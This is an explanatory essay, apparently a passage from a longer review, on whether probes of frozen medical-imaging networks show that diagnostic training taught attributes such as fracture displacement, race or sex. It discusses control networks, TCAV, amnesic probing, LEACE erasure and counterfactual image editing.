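These experiments didn't use X-rays, but they suggest that a probe of a hip detector should separate severe fractures from subtle ones much more easily than mild from moderate. A severely displaced fracture and a hairline crack look quite different, perhaps as different as a bus and a bicycle, whereas mild and moderate displacement are next to each other on a continuous scale. The Adelaide results can't confirm this prediction because the team didn't report accuracy for each grade.

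### The number of labels

In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) regrouped the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, into 127 coarser ones and trained a network, AlexNet, on them. They then took images from fine classes that had not been among the training labels, found the image with the most similar features to each, and checked whether it belonged to the same fine class. Accuracy was only about 15% lower than for a network trained on all 1,000 classes. They concluded that networks "implicitly discover" features for finer classes while learning coarser ones. This result is often more encouraging than it should be for a detector trained on two or three labels, far fewer than the 127 used here.

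The labels were less coarse than they sound, since 65 of the 127 were original classes that the regrouping left unchanged. Distinguishing 127 classes also takes many different features, some of which are bound to be useful for finer distinctions. Huh and colleagues compared this network with one trained on the fine labels, not with an untrained one, so the result doesn't show how much of the fine detail could have been read from a network without any training.

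Features preserve fine distinctions less well when training uses fewer distinct labels. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) reduced ImageNet to 11 coarse classes, and the resulting features were worse for recognising the 1,000 original classes than features trained without any labels. However, adding the coarse labels to the label-free training raised the share of images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same fine class from 42.8% to 51.4%.

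*Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) varied the number of coarse classes in CIFAR-100 from 5 to 20. The more coarse classes there were, the less a network gained from training on fine labels, and beyond 15 the gain was negligible. The paper conjectures that a network with more coarse classes to distinguish learns more features without needing fine labels. However, *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) found that even networks first trained on ImageNet with only five labels were significantly more robust after retraining on a new task than networks trained on that task from scratch.

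The Adelaide detector had at most three labels. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) ran the closest experiment on photographs in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They grouped eight CIFAR-10 classes into animals and objects, trained a network on those two labels, and saved copies of it during training. Then they retrained each copy to recognise all eight classes. The more collapsed a copy had been, the worse it did. They did not report results from linear probes on the frozen features because these did much worse than retraining. This is discouraging for reading subtypes out of a frozen two-label network, but without the figures we can't tell how much information was left.

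### Distinctions that training removes

Hui and colleagues also found that collapse is mostly confined to the training images. In networks whose training features had nearly collapsed, the features of new images still varied considerably. Researchers score probes on new patients, so a probe fitted to the same fractures that the detector was trained on learns from features that may have partly collapsed, and is then scored on features that haven't. It is probably better to fit the probe to patients who weren't in the detector's training data.

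Earlier layers may also keep more of the finer distinctions than the last one does. In a small network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, while the first layer collapsed least. They call this result preliminary.

The clearest example of training removing a distinction comes from Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*. They trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 group labels of CIFAR-100, using a supervised contrastive loss, which rewards a network for giving images with the same label similar features. During training, they regularly tested how well a linear probe could identify the 100 finer classes in new images. The probe's accuracy rose for about 200 epochs, reaching around 80% for some classes, and then fell to a low level, while accuracy on the 20 groups never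 fell.

In a related comparison, a probe's final accuracy on the finer classes was 26%. A probe that could recognise only the group and had to guess among its five classes would get at most 20%, so the features retained little of the finer distinction. When Xue and colleagues added a second loss that rewards the network for telling individual images apart, the accuracy was 41%.

In their mathematical analysis of a simple linear model, some solutions with the lowest possible loss keep the finer classes apart on new images and others don't, so the loss alone doesn't determine whether the distinction remains. The solution with the smallest weights merges the classes. The team conjectures that the training algorithm's tendency to find simple solutions eventually removes the distinction.

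Most diagnostic networks use an ordinary classification loss instead, and may be less at risk. According to *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), standard training doesn't enforce collapse in practice, while supervised contrastive training can push a network towards it. Many teams also stop training once the score on validation images stops improving, which may be well before the late phase that Papyan and colleagues studied. Papyan and colleagues also used the same number of images for every class, whereas only about 8% of the Adelaide images showed a fracture.

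A team could check how training affected its own detector by saving copies during training and fitting the same probe to each. If the probe's score for displacement rose and later fell, training would have made displacement easier to read from the features and then harder again. If the score was already high with the initial random weights and barely changed, training on fractures would have contributed little to it.

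## Does a successful readout show that diagnostic training taught the attribute?

The Adelaide team didn't run a control network, but other researchers have done this with chest X-rays, using the patient's race and sex as the attributes. Race is a useful test case because the disease labels don't include it and radiologists can't normally tell it from an X-ray. Race in these studies is self-reported.

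### Race in the features of a disease detector

In *Reading Race* (2021), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues first trained networks to predict race directly. The AUCs were between 0.96 and 0.99 on three large collections of chest X-rays, and at least 0.89 when the team tested each network on the other collections. The images clearly contain information about race, so a network trained only on disease might learn it too.

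To find out, the team trained a DenseNet-121 to detect 14 kinds of finding in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They then replaced the final layer and trained only the new one to predict race. The AUC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients, with each group compared against the other two.

They did the same with a network trained to recognise 1,509 individual patients, and got AUCs of 0.83 to 0.90. This result is harder to interpret. A network can only recognise patients who appeared in its training images, so the test images must have shown the same people, and the new layer may simply have learned the race of each of them.

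The *Reading Race* team decided in advance that a successful readout would suggest that the networks had "implicitly learned" to recognise race. The paper concludes that networks are likely to learn cues to race even when race has little to do with the disease, and to "incorporate these cues in their decision making". A readout can't support the second half of that conclusion, because it can't show whether the diagnosis depends on race. Oakden-Rayner, a co-author of the paper, had already made the inference in the first half in 2018, when she wrote that the hip detector had already learned fracture characteristics. The inference was reassuring for displacement and alarming for race, but it needs the same evidence in both cases.

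The journal version, Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, omits the test on the frozen disease detector from its main text and table of experiments, although a summary still says that performance held up when models were "optimised to do clinically motivated tasks". It also replaces the sentence about incorporating cues with the claim that models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes" for different racial groups. This claim is hardly more cautious, but it no longer relies on the readout. Gichoya and colleagues infer it from the ability of networks to recognise race, together with earlier reports that diagnostic models perform unequally, and they state that their own work established no new disparities.

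### The same test on four networks

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, repeated the test with the missing controls. They used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from which they took 127,118 images of 42,884 patients, and they kept each patient's images together when they divided the data. All the networks had the same design, DenseNet-121. These are the AUCs for race after training a new final layer on each frozen network:

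| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detector, trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detector, trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on photographs only (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The detector in the second row never saw an Asian or Black patient while it learned to detect disease, so that training can't have taught it to tell the groups apart. Race was still about as readable from it as from the first detector, so exposure to patients of different races isn't what makes race readable at this level. The first row would support the conclusion of *Reading Race* only if taken alone.

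The third network had not been trained on any X-rays, yet its scores are within 0.01 of the first detector's for every group. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.01 on either side. So a readout this good doesn't require a network trained on medical images or diagnoses, and it can't be evidence that a network was trained on either.

With random weights, the average over the three groups was 0.71, compared with 0.79 for the full disease detector and 0.5 for guessing. The untrained network therefore achieved almost three quarters of the detector's margin over guessing. *Reading Race* reports that networks trained on race could still predict it better than chance when the X-rays were shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. When the signal is so widespread, even the random transformation of an image by an untrained network will probably preserve some of it.

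Both networks scored well below what is possible, so a ceiling on the scores doesn't explain why they were similar, as it did in the invented example with the noisy displacement labels. Glocker and colleagues trained another DenseNet-121 on race from the start, and it reached 0.96 to 0.97. One trained on disease, race and sex together reached 0.95 to 0.96 for race, about 0.17 above the readout from the disease detector. Disease training could therefore have made race much easier to read, but it made almost no difference.

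The disease detectors started from the photograph-trained weights, so the comparison shows that disease training added very little to features that were already there. It doesn't show what the same training would have done to a network that started from random weights. The features may also differ despite the similar scores, because disease training could have removed some cues to race and introduced others.

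The amount of data may also matter. The new layers presumably learned from all 76,205 training images. With only a few hundred labelled patients, the disease detector might have outperformed the photograph network.

### Sex, another hospital and another design

For sex, the readout from the CheXpert disease detector had AUCs of 0.95 for White patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.94 for Black patients. A detector trained only on images of men did nearly as well, with 0.94, 0.91 and 0.93. The photograph network reached 0.92, 0.91 and 0.93, and the random network 0.86, 0.82 and 0.87. Without these comparisons, a reader would probably take the first set of scores as evidence that the disease detector had learned to recognise sex.

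Glocker and colleagues also repeated both tests on MIMIC-CXR, and on CheXpert with a different network design, ResNet-34. The table gives the average AUC over the three racial groups, calculated from their results.

| Attribute, images and design | Random weights | Photographs only | Disease detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, CheXpert, DenseNet-121 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Race, MIMIC-CXR, DenseNet-121 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
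| Race, CheXpert, ResNet-34 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Sex, CheXpert, DenseNet-121 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Sex, MIMIC-CXR, DenseNet-121 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Sex, CheXpert, ResNet-34 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The disease detector scores slightly higher than the photograph network in five of the six rows and slightly lower in the last. When the team trained their main CheXpert detector three times from different random seeds, its diagnostic scores varied by about 0.006, so a lead of 0.01 may just be variation between runs. The scores are also averages. On MIMIC-CXR, the disease detector's readout of race was better by 0.03 for White and Black patients but worse by 0.02 for Asian patients. Disease training may well have made a small contribution in some of these cases, but it is far smaller than one would infer from the readout score alone.

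The first column varies much more than the other two. For sex on CheXpert, a random DenseNet-121 scored 0.85 and a random ResNet-34 only 0.68. Comparing a DenseNet disease detector with a random ResNet would therefore show a large gain that comes partly from the design rather than from disease training. A control network must have the same design as the network it is compared with.

It also has to use the same images. The readout of race on MIMIC-CXR scored 0.80 to 0.86 in *Reading Race* but 0.77 to 0.81 in this study, although both teams used a DenseNet-121. They describe different data splits, which may explain part of the difference. Comparing the 0.86 for Black patients in *Reading Race* with this study's photograph control of 0.78 would give a gain that neither team observed.

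In addition to using readouts, Glocker and colleagues plotted the directions in which the disease detector's features varied most. They saw no obvious grouping by race or sex, though younger patients tended to lie near the images labelled "no finding". However, statistical tests showed that Black patients differed significantly from the other groups along the second of these directions and in the output for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The team found no strong evidence that the detectors use race, but warned that inspecting plots can miss weak associations.

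So their work shows that this test can't establish that disease detectors learn race, which leaves open whether they do. The journal version, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023), describes the earlier conclusion more mildly, as a warning that networks are "at risk of" incorporating such cues.

### Newer networks

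*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* later applied the frozen-network test to detectors for eye and skin disease as well as four chest X-ray tasks, and could read age, race and sex from their features. This shows that such readouts are common, but not where the information comes from, because the objection to readouts from chest networks also applies to those from skin networks.

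*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* studied a foundation model, a large general-purpose network that people can adapt to particular tasks. The model had learned from chest X-rays by self-supervision, finding patterns in the data without disease labels for each image. The study fitted a linear probe to the model's frozen features and compared the probe with three radiologists on 480 X-rays. It reports that the model encoded age, sex and race beyond human levels. Training on diagnostic labels therefore can't be necessary for such a readout.

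The largest comparison here is *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They ran 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR through frozen networks and fitted linear probes for 24 patient attributes. Their main analysis covers six networks that had not been trained on these images. Four were trained on everyday pictures, one on biomedical images with text, and one on chest X-rays with disease labels.

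The AUC was 0.942 for sex and 0.774 for heart failure. For race, with only Black and White patients compared, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across the six networks and averaged 0.83. If the figure for sex is also an average over the six, the four networks trained on everyday pictures must have averaged at least 0.91, even if the other two were perfect. Under the same assumption, those four must have averaged at least 0.66 for heart failure.

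That last figure matters because heart failure is a disease that can change how a chest X-ray looks, for example by enlarging the heart. Networks trained on everyday pictures evidently carry some information about the disease, or about things that accompany it, such as old age. But 0.66 is only a lower limit, and diagnostic training could still do much better.

Diagnostic training may also limit what a probe can find. Kim and colleagues calculated each network's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which its features vary. It was 5.6 for the network trained on chest diseases and 109.4 for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs. This fits the earlier argument that training on a few coarse labels removes variation that doesn't help predict those labels. But the two networks also differ in design, so one can't attribute the whole difference to the diagnostic labels.

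Medical training made little difference to the readout of anatomy either. In Wesp and colleagues' study, the general-purpose DINOv3 did about as well as the medically trained BiomedParse. But race, sex and normal anatomy are an imperfect guide to fractures, because they are visible over large parts of the image and a network can detect them without finding a lesion.

### Might fracture character be different?

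A defender of the Adelaide claim could rely heavily on how widely cues to race are spread across an image. *Reading Race* found that one ninth of a chest X-ray was enough to distinguish White patients from others with an AUC of up to 0.88, and that removing any single ninth left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Because the cues are so widespread, they survive when a network averages its features over the regions. A displaced hip fracture takes up a small part of the image, so averaging would weaken a random network's response to it much more.

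Displacement is also closely related to the label, unlike race. When Banerjee and colleagues tried to predict race from the disease labels alone, the AUCs were only 0.52 to 0.61. Features for race would therefore do little to help a chest detector predict disease, whereas a feature for a step in the outline of the bone would help a fracture detector find fractures. Plots of the chest detector's features give this argument some support, because age, which is strongly associated with disease, was the only patient characteristic that formed a visible pattern.

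ChexFract provides similar evidence. When Nechaev and colleagues trained two chest networks further on fractures, the readout of whether a fracture was present improved by 0.05 to 0.14, several times the gain that disease training gave for race or sex. Fractures were the target of that training, though, so the gain for displacement is probably between the gains for fractures and race.

This is a good reason to expect that fracture training contributed something in Adelaide, but the team didn't run the experiment that would test it. The point about averaging applies less to their probe than to an ordinary linear one, because the LSTM could weight the regions separately. A probe of that size could probably have extracted a good deal from a random network too, since the controls for race and sex extracted a substantial signal from random features with only a single new layer.

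We therefore can't credit fracture training with any of the 98% for fracture character until someone runs the same probe on a DenseNet with random weights, the Adelaide detector's starting point. Probing a network trained on photographs would then help to show whether training on fractures in particular made the difference.

Following the example of the detector trained only on White patients, a team could train a hip detector on sound hips and on fractures with subtle or mild displacement, then probe it for severe displacement, which was absent from its training. If the grades in the Adelaide training set resembled those of the 643 listed fractures, about 1,000 of its 2,923 training fractures would qualify. A detector trained on so few might be worse in general, so it should be compared with one trained on 1,000 fractures of all grades. If severe displacement were equally readable from both,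 the presence of severely displaced fractures in the training set would not explain the readout.

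## Does the network use the attribute when it makes a diagnosis?

A network can encode an attribute without using it to make a diagnosis. For example, a fracture detector's last layer might have only two features, $h_1$, which responds to signs of a break, and $h_2$, which is 1 for displaced fractures and −1 for undisplaced ones. The network computes its score by squeezing $h_1$ into the range from 0 to 1. A probe that reads $h_2$ will get the displacement of every fracture right, but changing $h_2$ to any other value would not change the score.

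Now tilt the output weights, so that the score is $0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$.

| Fracture | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score with weights 1 and 0 | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Undisplaced | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The probe is still right every time because it uses the features, which haven't changed. But displacement now adds 1.2 to the score. With weights of $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, it would add $2\sin\theta$, which can be anything from 0 to 2 while the probe stays perfectly accurate. So we can't tell from a probe's accuracy how much the attribute matters to the diagnosis. This also applies to the readouts of race that Glocker and colleagues compared.

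If a network has only two features, we can tell whether it uses the attribute by looking at the weights. In a real network, an attribute is usually spread over many features, and there may be several layers between those features and the score. To test whether the attribute affects the score, researchers change the features slightly, erase the attribute from them, or edit the image and run the network again.

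### Nudging the features

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). A researcher collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images, then trains a linear classifier, or probe, to separate the two sets using the features of one layer. The concept activation vector $v$ is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1. It points from the random images towards the concept.

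The next step is to ask how the score changes when the features of an image move a tiny distance along $v$:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g\big(f(x) + \epsilon v\big) - g\big(f(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla g\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of features of image $x$, and $g$ is the rest of the network, which turns those features into an unsqueezed score. $S(x)$ is the directional derivative. In the example, displacement lies along $v = (0, 1)$, so $S$ is 0 for the original detector and 0.6 for the tilted one. The TCAV score is the share of images in a class for which $S$ is positive. If it is 0.9 for stripes and zebras, a nudge towards stripes raises the zebra score in 90% of zebra pictures.

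Any set of images will yield a vector, even if the images have nothing in common. So the team refits the vector, typically 500 times, each time against a different batch of random images, and keeps a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. Using this check, the team discarded a result in which "dotted" had seemed important for recognising zebras.

They also tried TCAV on a problem where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on images without captions, where a network that still recognised cabs must have relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps from the same kind of network correctly judged whether the picture or the caption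 mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

In the medical case, the network graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, the TCAV score was high for signs that doctors use at that level and low for one that they don't. For level 1, it was also fairly high for a kind of aneurysm more typical of level 2, which may explain why the network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor the team consulted said she wanted the model to give that sign less importance. The team doesn't report removing the sign to see whether the grade dropped, so this explanation of the errors is plausible but untested.

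TCAV counts only the sign of $S$, so a negligible effect can earn the same score as a large one. This matters most at the end of a network. In the Adelaide detector, only averaging and a weighted sum follow the last layer, so a given nudge changes the unsqueezed score by the same amount for every X-ray, and the TCAV score there has to be 0 or 1. The size of $S$ would be more informative. (DeepMiner's ranking of units also relied on the output weights, but it didn't involve changing anything.)

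### Erasing the attribute

A bigger intervention is to remove the direction altogether and measure the diagnosis again:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The term $h \cdot v$ is how far the features extend along $v$, so subtracting that much of $v$ leaves them with no component in that direction. In the example, both fractures end up with the features (1, 0). The original detector still scores each of them 1. The tilted detector, which had scored them 1.4 and 0.2, now scores both 0.8.

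A real attribute may still be readable after one probe's direction is removed. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore fit a linear probe, remove its direction, and repeat with a new probe until none does better than always guessing the most common label. They used this method to remove one grammatical property at a time from the language model BERT, then checked how well it still predicted words.

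| Property, all figures in % | Majority guess | Linear probe | Words right, before | Words right, random directions removed | Words right, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 86.1 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

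The third row is a real case of the two-feature example. A probe identified where phrases start far more accurately than guessing would, yet removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by removal, though six is a small sample for a correlation.

The random removals serve as a control, because any damage to the features can hurt a model. Removing the directions that encode parts of speech lowered word prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by only about 4. The last row, for grammatical relations, is much less convincing because erasing them took 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. The team also gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained the layers that followed. Accuracy recovered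 fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so that removal had destroyed other information too.

The result for phrases comes from an experiment in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues instead hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than the random removal did. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer than the one they changed.

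### When erasure gives the wrong answer

Both nudging and erasing depend on having the right direction, and a probe may not find it. Displaced fractures are easier to see, so they might tend to have a higher $h_1$ as well. A probe fitted to such fractures could then settle on a slanted direction like $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, even though $h_2$ alone would have been enough. Erasing that direction does this to the original detector, which ignores displacement:

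| Fracture | Features before | Features after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced | (1, 1) | (0.16, −0.12) | 1 | 0.16 |
| Undisplaced | (1, −1) | (1.12, −0.84) | 1 | 1.12 |

The erasure damaged $h_1$, so the score for the displaced fracture collapses. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the detector had been using displacement, when the score depends on it only after the erasure. Displacement is still detectable, since −0.12 and −0.84 are easy to tell apart. Another round of erasure would remove it, but with only two features, that would leave nothing to diagnose with. The slanted direction also makes the TCAV result misleading, because $S$ is now 0.6 for a detector that doesn't use $h_2$.

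Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even under conditions that should favour the probe, where the attribute has its own features, separate from those for the main task, and they predict it perfectly. But the probe they analyse is trained to make the gap between the two groups as wide as possible. If the main-task features help to separate the cases nearest the boundary, using them widens the gap, so the trained probe gives them some weight.

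They then tested repeated erasure on text classifiers that they had trained not to use the attribute. One classifier detected whether a sentence contained a number word, and the attribute to be erased was sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of random guessing, and it fell faster when length was more closely correlated with the right answer. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. When the labels for length and number words agreed in 80% of cases, the classifier had become more dependent on length by the time its accuracy started to drop, and changing the length moved its output by about 25 percentage points. Under amnesic probing, the drop in accuracy would have counted as proof that the classifier had used length all along.

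Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any erasure method on a classifier known not to use the attribute, since the method should not affect that classifier. That seems a sensible minimum. Erasure can still provide fairly good evidence that later layers weren't relying on displacement if diagnosis stays as accurate after its removal and a fresh probe confirms that it is gone, but a drop in accuracy is ambiguous.

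A newer method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), removes the attribute in one step, without a series of probes. As *LIBERTy* (2026) explains, it changes the rest of the features as little as possible. It guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the attribute from the data used to fit LEACE. For this to hold, displaced and undisplaced fractures must end up with the same average features. So if the features also respond more strongly to cracks in displaced fractures, LEACE will remove that difference too.

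Refining the method cannot fully solve this problem, because the attribute and the signs of disease may really occur together. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that a network's features might respond only to disease and still reveal a patient's group, because the disease is more common or looks different in one group, and that erasing the group then risks erasing signs of the disease. The overlap is even closer for hips, because displacement is itself a sign of fracture.

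Researchers have started to apply such interventions to medical networks. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) runs LEACE on the features of chest X-ray networks to test whether removing demographic information changes what the features leak, but it does not test whether a diagnosis depends on that information. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to split the features of a model that writes radiology text into latents. It sets single latents to zero or amplifies them, measures how the errors in the text change, and ranks the latents by this effect as well as by how strongly they are associated with errors. Measuring effects in this way would improve most of the work on naming latents, where researchers usually stop once a latent has a plausible name.

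### Editing the picture

Researchers can test this by altering the image, without finding a direction in the network's features that represents the attribute. They run the network on the original and altered images, and any difference in the score comes from the alteration. However, it is hard to alter one thing in an image without changing anything else.

In a 2023 preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five networks that tell melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two smartphone apps. For each network, the team trained image generators to alter a photograph just enough to change the verdict while keeping it realistic. Every photograph yielded a "benign" version and a "malignant" one. The team compared these with each other rather than with the original photograph, so that a quirk the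 generator added to every picture would not look like a difference. Two dermatologists, working separately and without knowing which version was which, examined thousands of pairs, said which picture looked more like melanoma, and wrote down how the two differed.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for all five networks, and it usually shifted the prediction towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. Several networks also responded to irregular pigment patterns and the number of colours. Some predictions were also affected by differences that are harder to justify, namely hair on the surrounding skin, brown spots and a pink tinge, and the same attribute could count towards melanoma in one network and against it in another. The surrounding skin was often darker in the malignant versions, but the team could not tell whether this reflected skin tone or lighting,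 because the generator may mix the two.

The team could test the pink tinge directly because a simple formula can change a picture's colour. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 images in one collection and ran the networks again. One network scored pinker images as more benign and another scored them as more malignant, in line with the dermatologists' notes. The largest change was a fall of 0.17. This is the strongest evidence in the study, but it covers only one attribute. DeGrave and colleagues say that existing techniques can't reliably change most of the others in isolation. They trained the generators to alter only what affects the diagnosis, but if one edit both darkens a lesion and adds a colour, comparing the two images doesn't show how much each change contributed.

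The journal version appeared in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. In *More than skin deep* (2024), the Allen School's account of the work, senior author Su-In Lee argues that heatmaps suit dermatology badly because the signs of skin disease overlap and consist of textures and tones. A heatmap can show that a lesion matters, but not whether its colour, border or pattern matters, because all three lie in the same place.

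Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, went further in separating attributes. Their generator, StylEx, builds an image from a long list of numbers, many of which each control a single visible property. They trained it so that the classifier's output for a rebuilt image would be close to its output for the original. They then raised or lowered one number at a time, ran the classifier on each result and kept the numbers that changed its output by more than 0.15 in the most images. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists examined the edited images and discussed what each number did.

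The experiments covered eight tasks on photographs of the retina and outer eye and on chest X-rays. As a doctor would hope, spokes in the lens raised the score for cataract, and an enlarged left side of the heart raised the score for an abnormal chest X-ray. But the exposure of the X-ray also affected the abnormality score (the paper is inconsistent about whether lighter or darker images scored higher). The panel suspected that portable machines, which hospitals often use for sicker patients, explained this. In photographs of the outer eye, thicker eyeliner raised the scores for both female sex and low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the classifier may have been using make-up as a clue to sex.

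Lang and colleagues warn that their method was not designed to assess causality. That is true for the causes of disease, since nobody thinks eyeliner causes anaemia. But the edit is an experiment on the classifier, because the team changed the picture and the output changed. The edit may have changed more than the eyeliner, though. The panel named each attribute by looking at it, and for some attributes the experts could see a change but could not describe it.

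*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) objects that such methods use one black box to explain another. An edited image may reflect what the classifier responds to, what the generator has learned to draw, or an accident of the search. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* reports edited scans that eye specialists could hardly tell from real ones. Such realism doesn't show which of these is the case, because even a flawless image can differ from the original in two ways at once. The 2026 paper favours a less realistic image that stays close to the original and that the classifier assigns to the other class.

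Work on chest X-rays continues along both lines. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a model that edits X-rays to expose and correct shortcuts in other networks. In its main test, *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) blacks out the region that seems to matter for an answer, rather than using a generator. As a control, it blacks out a box of the same size elsewhere in the image. The original answer became much less likely only when the chosen region was missing. This control serves the same purpose as the random directions in amnesic probing, and tests that use edited images would benefit from one too.

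### Where the tests disagree

If the direction is slanted, nudging and erasure can wrongly indicate that a network uses displacement. Testing the network on an edited image would avoid this mistake, assuming the edit moved the bone and changed nothing else.

The opposite disagreement is just as likely. In the original two-feature detector, $h_1$ responds to signs of a break, and an earlier layer may have computed it partly from the step in the outline. Moving the bone back into place in the picture would then lower $h_1$ and the score, while erasing $h_2$ would still have no effect. Both results would be correct, because the detector uses displacement to compute $h_1$ and ignores the separate copy in $h_2$. Neural collapse would tend to produce this pattern, so erasing displacement only from the last layer may miss most of its influence.

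Averages can hide an effect as well. In the earlier toy network, a crack and a step each have a weight of 4. Setting the step to zero lowers the 82-year-old woman's score from 0.88 to 0.17, because her displaced fracture had hardly any visible crack. The score for the undisplaced fracture only drops from 0.88 to 0.83. If most of the fractures in a test set had clear cracks, the overall accuracy would barely change, even though scores would fall sharply for the patients whose diagnosis depended on the step.

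### A test for displacement in a hip detector

A team would start with labelled fractures from patients the detector was not trained on. It would use some of those patients to fit the direction for displacement at several layers, and the others for the test. It should record the score before it is squeezed into the range 0 to 1, because many displaced fractures probably score close to 1 already, and a fall from 6 to 4 before squeezing becomes a fall of only 0.016 afterwards, from 0.998 to 0.982.

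Erasure needs a decision about what to put in place of the attribute. *LIBERTy* uses LEACE only where a value of zero naturally means that the attribute is absent. Displacement qualifies, since a fracture can be undisplaced, whereas no hip is neither left nor right. The simple formula leaves every hip at zero along $v$, which in the two-feature example lies halfway between displaced and undisplaced. It would be better to give every displaced fracture the typical undisplaced value:

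$$h' = h - (h \cdot v - m)\,v$$

where $m$ is the average of $h \cdot v$ over the undisplaced fractures. The change in score then estimates how much the detector's confidence owed to the displacement. The team would do the same with random directions and with the direction for left and right. It would also need a detector for which it knew the answer. One way to get it is to stamp a small mark on half of the X-rays, regardless of whether the hip is broken, and train a detector on them. Erasing the mark should leave that detector's diagnoses alone, and running it on the same X-rays without the mark would confirm that it never relied on it.

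The detector can stay as it is for the edited images, because the method works with an existing frozen classifier, according to Google Research's online summary, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. The generator would move the broken parts together or apart in small steps. Radiologists who didn't know the intended grade would then judge the displacement in each picture and note anything else that had changed. They would probably find quite a few other changes, because closing the gap between two pieces of bone also makes the crack harder to see. To separate the two effects, some edits would have to fade the crack without moving the bone. The team could also compare real fractures matched for visibility, which needs no generator.

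The Adelaide team ran none of these tests in its 2018 experiment, and the medical studies above concern eyes, skin and chests.

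## What else can be read out besides the signs a doctor would name?

The Adelaide probe's sentences had no slots for the X-ray machine or the urgency of the doctor's request, so they would have left these out even if the detector's features encoded them. In the same year, Oakden-Rayner and Gale co-authored a study that looked for such information using hip X-rays from New York.

### What varies most between hip X-rays

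Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018; journal version 2019), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, collected 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai Health System, of which 3% showed a fracture. They ran the X-rays through a network trained on everyday photographs, kept its 2,048 averaged features, and calculated the principal components of these features. The first component is the direction in which the X-rays differ most, the second is the direction at right angles to it in which they differ most, and so on.

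Scanner model was the best predictor of a hip X-ray's position along the first component, explaining 59% of the variation (R² = 0.59). It was also the best predictor for eight of the first ten components, so the largest differences in how the network represented the X-rays were mostly related to the scanner used.

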